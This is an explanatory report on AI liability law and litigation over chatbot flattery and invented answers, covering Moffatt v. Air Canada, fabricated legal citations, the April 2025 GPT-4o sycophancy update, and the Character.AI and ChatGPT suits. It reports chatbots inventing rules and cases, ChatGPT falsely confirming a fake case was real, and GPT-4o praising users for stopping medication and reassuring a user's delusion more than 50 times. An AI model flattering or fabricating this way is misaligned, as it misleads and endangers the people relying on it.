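The bill would put more responsibility on labs than the EU directive does. A deployer could ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. In the wellbeing app example, the start-up might be dropped from the case and the lab might have to pay all the damages. That would depend on whether the start-up's prompt counted as a substantial modification, which is unclear.

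The bill would also stop courts from enforcing contract terms between a developer and a deployer that unreasonably limit liability for harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A term capping liability at one year's fees might therefore be unenforceable, whereas the EU directive has little effect on such caps.

Senators have also discussed a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking such steps. Because the duty focuses on catastrophic risks, it probably wouldn't cover everyday flattery. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it could even reduce protection against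 such flaws. Another bill, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), but it wouldn't address flattery either.

Colorado's law came closest to a general duty to tell deployers about known flaws. As passed in 2024, it required developers of high-risk systems to inform deployers of known or reasonably foreseeable limitations. Deployers had to assess the systems' effects and let people appeal decisions. Only the state's attorney general could enforce these duties. Legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026 and reopened the law that year, so the 2024 text is a better guide to how a state might divide the duties than to what companies must now do.

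California's AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the bank's chatbot invented a rule in California, neither the bank nor the lab could defend itself by saying the chatbot acted on its own. They could still dispute that the answer caused the loss, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if they might otherwise think it was human, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Injured users can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This minimum makes it worthwhile to sue over losses that would otherwise often be too small. But the law excludes customer-service chatbots like the bank's, and doesn't ban flattery.

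### Cost, innovation and open-source models

Critics of these laws worry about cost, and Freeman and colleagues expect the EU directive to lead to more claims. If one user in 100,000 won €30,000 each year, the average cost would be 30 cents per user per year. A start-up with 50,000 users could afford the average of €15,000 a year more easily than a single €30,000 claim, so it would want insurance. Insurers have little experience of such claims and might charge far more than the average, and companies would also have to pay lawyers to fight claims that failed. However, the injuries cost just as much without liability, and users pay for them instead.

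Liability could also discourage useful products. A lab that feared claims over psychological harm might make its model respond coldly, as models did in tests when a prompt put accuracy first, or refuse to discuss distress. Either could also harm vulnerable users. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* says innovation and safety are "not mutually exclusive". In Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin argues that the right to sue would force companies to design with safety in mind. His argument is more plausible when a lab can reduce flattery without making its model colder.

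The American bill is harder to defend as fair. Barnes & Thornburg point out that it would apply to new lawsuits even if the harm happened before it became law. That might compensate some victims, but it can't change how carefully companies designed the models that had already caused harm.

Open-source developers can't control who uses their models or charge every user for the risk. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the start-up had built its app on such a model, the start-up, rather than the model's developer, would be liable for the model's defects. The exemption protects volunteers and university researchers, but it leaves the user with nobody else to claim from if the start-up runs out of money.

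It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away a model's weights and sells related services. The directive defines open-source software by its openly shared source code, which a release of weights may not include. A court could also decide that the free release is part of the company's business. A lab that expected to be liable might stop releasing weights. But if every free release were exempt, a lab could avoid liability for a model it knew flattered users by giving it away and earning money from something else.

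## Court cases and official actions over flattery and invented answers

Most of the new liability laws haven't produced judgments yet, so courts have decided disputes about chatbots under older law on negligence, defamation, product defects and lawyers' professional duties. In the main cases over invented answers, a deployer and many users lost, while a developer won. Nearly all the suits over flattery are against companies that trained the model themselves, and none appears to have reached a verdict.

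### An airline answers for its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the airline's lower bereavement fare within 90 days. But the airline didn't give that discount after travel, and it refused his claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay him C$812, including interest and fees.

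Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't.

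This case is very close to the bank example, where the customer also relied on an invented rule while the true one was a click away. The same reasoning would require the bank to refund the £10, though the bank could argue that its customer was partly at fault for starting with a mistaken theory. The tribunal's rulings also don't bind other courts. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT existed, and Air Canada didn't explain how it worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. But Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. He didn't have to consider whether a supplier should pay part of the damages, because Moffatt sued only the airline.

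Pieces Technologies, an integrator, sold hospitals a product that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about harmful uses it knows of or reasonably could know of. This gave hospitals some of the information that model cards usually lack.

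### Lawyers answer for invented precedents

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and available in the main legal databases. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using AI, but he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by standing by the cases after the court questioned them.

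Lawyers have kept submitting invented material to courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It had about 500 entries in early November 2025 and was growing by several a day. Even at two a day, it would have passed 1,200 by December 2026. Many entries concern people who represented themselves without legal training or a subscription to a legal database.

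Lawyers can check every case they cite, but they don't always realise that they need to. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a lawyer told a California appeal court that he had written the brief himself and used ChatGPT only to improve it. Of the 23 quotations from cases in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 but refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't noticed the fakes either.

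These rulings don't clear the developer, because a judge who punishes a lawyer is enforcing the lawyer's duty to the court and has no reason to consider whether the lab could have trained the model to guess less. The fines seem to have done little to stop the problem, perhaps because only the fined firm learns from each one.

### OpenAI wins a defamation case

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who wrote about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and gave it a link. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links. When he tried again, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl found this out within about an hour and a half and published nothing, but Walters sued OpenAI.

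Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on several grounds, including that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't read the document, OpenAI had warned users about false answers, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Walters also admitted he had suffered no actual loss.

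Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a model that it knew could invent facts. Cason disagreed because OpenAI had shown that it worked hard to reduce such errors and to warn people about them, and Walters hadn't shown what a more careful developer would have done. A claimant today could offer better evidence, since researchers have measured how much some training and checking methods reduce guessing.

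The warnings helped OpenAI because defamation depends on what the reader believes about someone else. Riehl, the reader in that case, was a journalist and checked the answer. A warning wouldn't necessarily defeat a claim by a reader like Moffatt, a grieving customer who believed a false answer without checking it and lost money.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, could have a stronger case than Walters. It sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers cancelled contracts because an AI search summary falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. A Florida pastor alleges physical harm from inaccurate medical advice that ChatGPT gave him, often mixed with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He claims that the advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

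### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting ChatGPT replies that praised absurd business ideas and applauded people for stopping their medication. OpenAI published two explanations over the following week, which are still the most detailed account a lab has given of how it released a sycophantic model.

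OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked helpful, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the ratings have a weight of 10% and the main signal 90%, the frank answer wins by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. If the ratings' weight rises to 30%, the frank answer loses by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

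Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the model had done well in standard tests and in an A/B test with a small share of users. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published *Model Spec* told its models not to flatter. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

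Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced much of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI was the developer, integrator and deployer, so it could use a quick, partial fix while it prepared a complete one. A bank that rented the model could have changed its own prompt just as fast, but it could have returned to the previous version only if OpenAI still offered it.

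By its own account, OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a general risk but not how sycophantic this model was. That is a weak excuse, because it could have tested for sycophancy before the release, as it later promised to do. Users' approval in the A/B test counted in favour of the release, which answers one of the questions that former consumer-protection officials at Georgetown wanted to ask the labs.

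Some users missed GPT-4o's warmth. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Garcia and the claim that Google supplied a component

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that her son had become addicted to the app, that characters had drawn him into sexualised conversations, and that one had encouraged him to end his life. Her complaint is partly about sycophancy, but more about characters built to seem human and return a user's affection.

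On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead, dismissing only the claim for intentionally causing emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

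Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but the court allowed the theory that Google was a component part manufacturer. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, Garcia alleged that the founders first built the model at Google, that Google gave the app technology and access to its cloud computers, that it took a substantial part in integrating the model, and that this integration made the app defective. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the court considered these allegations enough for Google to face liability under product law. Google strongly disagreed and told ABC7 News, in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, that it had not designed the app "or any component part of it".

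The allegations about Google's knowledge could help either side. According to Garcia, the founders wanted to release an earlier chatbot while they worked at Google, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some of its employees had worried that people would read too much meaning into what a chatbot wrote. A jury might conclude that Google knew the danger and supported the founders' next company anyway, or that it had been careful with its own product and had no control over someone else's.

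No jury will decide this in Garcia's case if her settlement holds. Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January to settle with her and several other families, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The terms are secret, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case.

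AI labs are usually much less involved with their customers than Google allegedly was with Character.AI. In 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI that included a licence for its technology, and rehired both founders. A claimant suing a lab that had only sold access to its model would have to base the claim on a defect in the model itself.

### The suits over ChatGPT

On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that 12 suits against OpenAI be coordinated so that one judge could manage their shared questions. OpenAI supported coordination. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. The order paused all 12 cases until the new judge was appointed and did not decide whether OpenAI was at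 fault.

The claimants' lawyers allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT with "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". They also object to its memory of personal details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to prolong conversations. They argue that these features made users dependent on it, and that OpenAI did not properly test for this danger or warn people about it.

Allan Brooks's case is the clearest example of sycophancy. *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, had spent about 300 hours over three weeks that year talking to ChatGPT about mathematics. He came to believe he had made a world-changing discovery. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described the idea to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly wrong.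 This resembles the spiral that Chandra and colleagues modelled, except that their simulated user had no second chatbot to ask.

The coordinated suits are about GPT-4o in general, not only the update that OpenAI withdrew. Raine died two weeks before that update, so it can't have contributed to his death. His parents have to show that the earlier version was already defective. The withdrawal helps them prove that OpenAI could make the model less flattering, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI knew the earlier version was dangerous.

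OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. In its November 2025 reply to his parents, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT, because its terms prohibit under-18s from using it without a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from evading its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The argument for user responsibility is hardest to defend in cases like this, because a company can foresee that teenagers in distress will break its terms.

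*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), in the National Law Review, discusses four legal questions that courts have not yet settled. Section 230, mentioned in the table, is a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them.

| Question | Claimants' position | Companies' position | Rulings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a product? | Yes, because the claims are about its design | OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service | In *Garcia*, yes for claims about design features |
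| Is its output protected speech? | No, because it doesn't express anyone's thoughts | Yes, because users have a right to receive it | In *Garcia*, the judge wasn't prepared to say yes at that stage |
| Does Section 230 protect the company? | No, because the company designed the harmful features | AI companies will probably argue that it does | None in these cases |
| Can a model have a design defect? | Yes, because the company could have made it less flattering | Perhaps not, because nobody can trace an answer to a particular piece of code | No final ruling |

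Branum, whose organisation joined a brief in *Garcia*, argues in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that if free speech law doesn't protect chatbots' output, governments could restrict the viewpoints people get from them. That worry is reasonable for a law that bans opinions, but it seems weaker for flattery, because a court wouldn't need to decide which answer is right to find fault with a model that changes its answer to suit the user.

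Some of the people who died never used ChatGPT. In the First County Bank case, a 56-year-old Connecticut man killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid beliefs. The bank is also suing Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, alleging that it approved GPT-4o's release knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. A second suit over the same deaths is in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it, holding that the state cases wouldn't resolve every claim in it, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling was about which court should hear the claims, so it doesn't suggest they will succeed.

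An on-screen warning would not have helped the mother, who wasn't the one reading it, and she had not agreed to OpenAI's terms. But a company can argue that it can't foresee what a particular user will do to someone else. OpenAI makes this argument about a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, contending that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

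In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the claimants, announced three more suits, which it expects to be added to the coordinated cases. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and the other two concern adults who allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis.

### What state attorneys general have asked for

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 companies about sycophantic and delusional answers. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists their main demands as robust safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, with commitments due by 16 January 2026. The attorneys general also wanted outside audits, named executives with responsibility for the problem, and notices to users who had received such answers.

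A recall procedure makes particular sense for a rented model, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew the GPT-4o update within about a day. But the attorneys general sent the same demands to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train their own models, and to small companion-app companies, some of which may rent a model they can't retrain.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints have long passages of text in common. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and keep them talking. They also accuse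 it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and some complaints also cover AI agents that commit computer crimes.

The states also allege that OpenAI falsely described its products as "trustworthy and reliable", and they include poor tax advice among the harms. This allegation is the closest in any of these actions to the bank customer's problem. Product liability law mostly excludes financial losses, but a state can usually sue over a misleading claim without proving what each customer lost, so it can act on errors that are too small for individual customers to sue over. OpenAI may also have trouble reconciling its marketing with its contracts, in which it tells customers to check the answers themselves.

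These allegations have not been proven. Nine state courts may now consider similar claims under different laws and could reach different conclusions about the same model. If the states win, they could get court orders that change ChatGPT for everyone, whereas a private settlement usually pays one family and leaves the model unchanged.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the main cause. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which cites reporting by 404 Media. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

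The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), so the buyer takes the app without its old debts and lawsuits. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the buyer's November contract requires the court to find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale. If the court approves this term, someone harmed by the app in 2025 can't sue the company that runs it in 2027.

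That person can still claim a share of the sale money. A buyer called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Both sales need approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. The total of more than $52 million may not cover the company's debt. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts that debt at more than $50 million, and it could be much higher. The company was also losing $8–9 million a month in August. At that rate it would lose a further $21–24 million between the filing and the planned completion of the sales on 31 December.

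A bankrupt company normally pays bankruptcy lawyers, its running costs during the case, and lenders with security over its assets before people with injury claims. If $15 million were left for ordinary creditors owed $75 million, each would receive 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $3 million claim would get $600,000. Any liability insurance would help. Families who settled in January may have fared better, because their 90-day deadline passed about six months before the bankruptcy.

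Those families could also sue Google, but a later claimant may have no similar defendant. To save money, Character Technologies stopped developing its own models and began retraining models whose weights other companies had released. The theory that kept Google as a defendant in *Garcia* would be hard to use against a lab that posts weights online, because the lab hasn't helped integrate them into the app. The claimant would be left with a bankrupt deployer, an example of the judgment-proof problem.

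Bankruptcy can also affect who has to fix the product. In October a coalition of state attorneys general gave the court their conditions for any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that these include better age checks, crisis safeguards and the removal of characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers. Pennsylvania's medical board had already taken action in May over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor. The states warned that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on chats with minors. Yet Rijo reports that the buyer's November contract rules out any court-imposed obligation the buyer hasn't accepted. The company replies that the buyer is committed to its safety standards and that the sale will exclude under-18s' accounts.

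Bankruptcy generally pauses private suits against a company, including those brought by families, but a state can continue to enforce its laws. Kentucky, which sued Character Technologies in January 2026, could still seek a court order against the company, though the state would have to join the other creditors to collect any money.

### Why no court has divided a loss between a lab and an integrator

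No published ruling appears to have decided whether a business can recover damages from an independent lab whose model misled the business's customers. The closest case is *Garcia*, but there a bereaved mother sued both Google and Character.AI, and the two companies were hardly independent of each other. In most of the other cases, the defendant both trained the model and ran the chatbot, so the judge did not need to separate the two roles.

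The labs' contracts are part of the explanation, because they cap what an integrator can recover and send disputes to private arbitration. An arbitrator may already have decided such a claim without the public knowing. An integrator may also prefer a private refund to suing a supplier it still depends on.

The disputes that reach court are far from typical. People sue over deaths and breakdowns because those losses justify years of litigation, and nobody seems to have sued over an answer that was merely too long. The lawyers who asked for the coordination said more than 700 million people use ChatGPT each week. Twelve suits amount to about one for every 58 million users, but that ratio is almost useless for estimating how often flattery does harm, since most people who act on bad advice never find a lawyer, and some who sue may be wrong about the cause. Many of the strongest claims also settle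 before a judge can rule on them.

Deployers usually bear smaller losses themselves. Air Canada may have had a good claim against whoever supplied its chatbot, but the C$812 award was too small to justify the legal fees.
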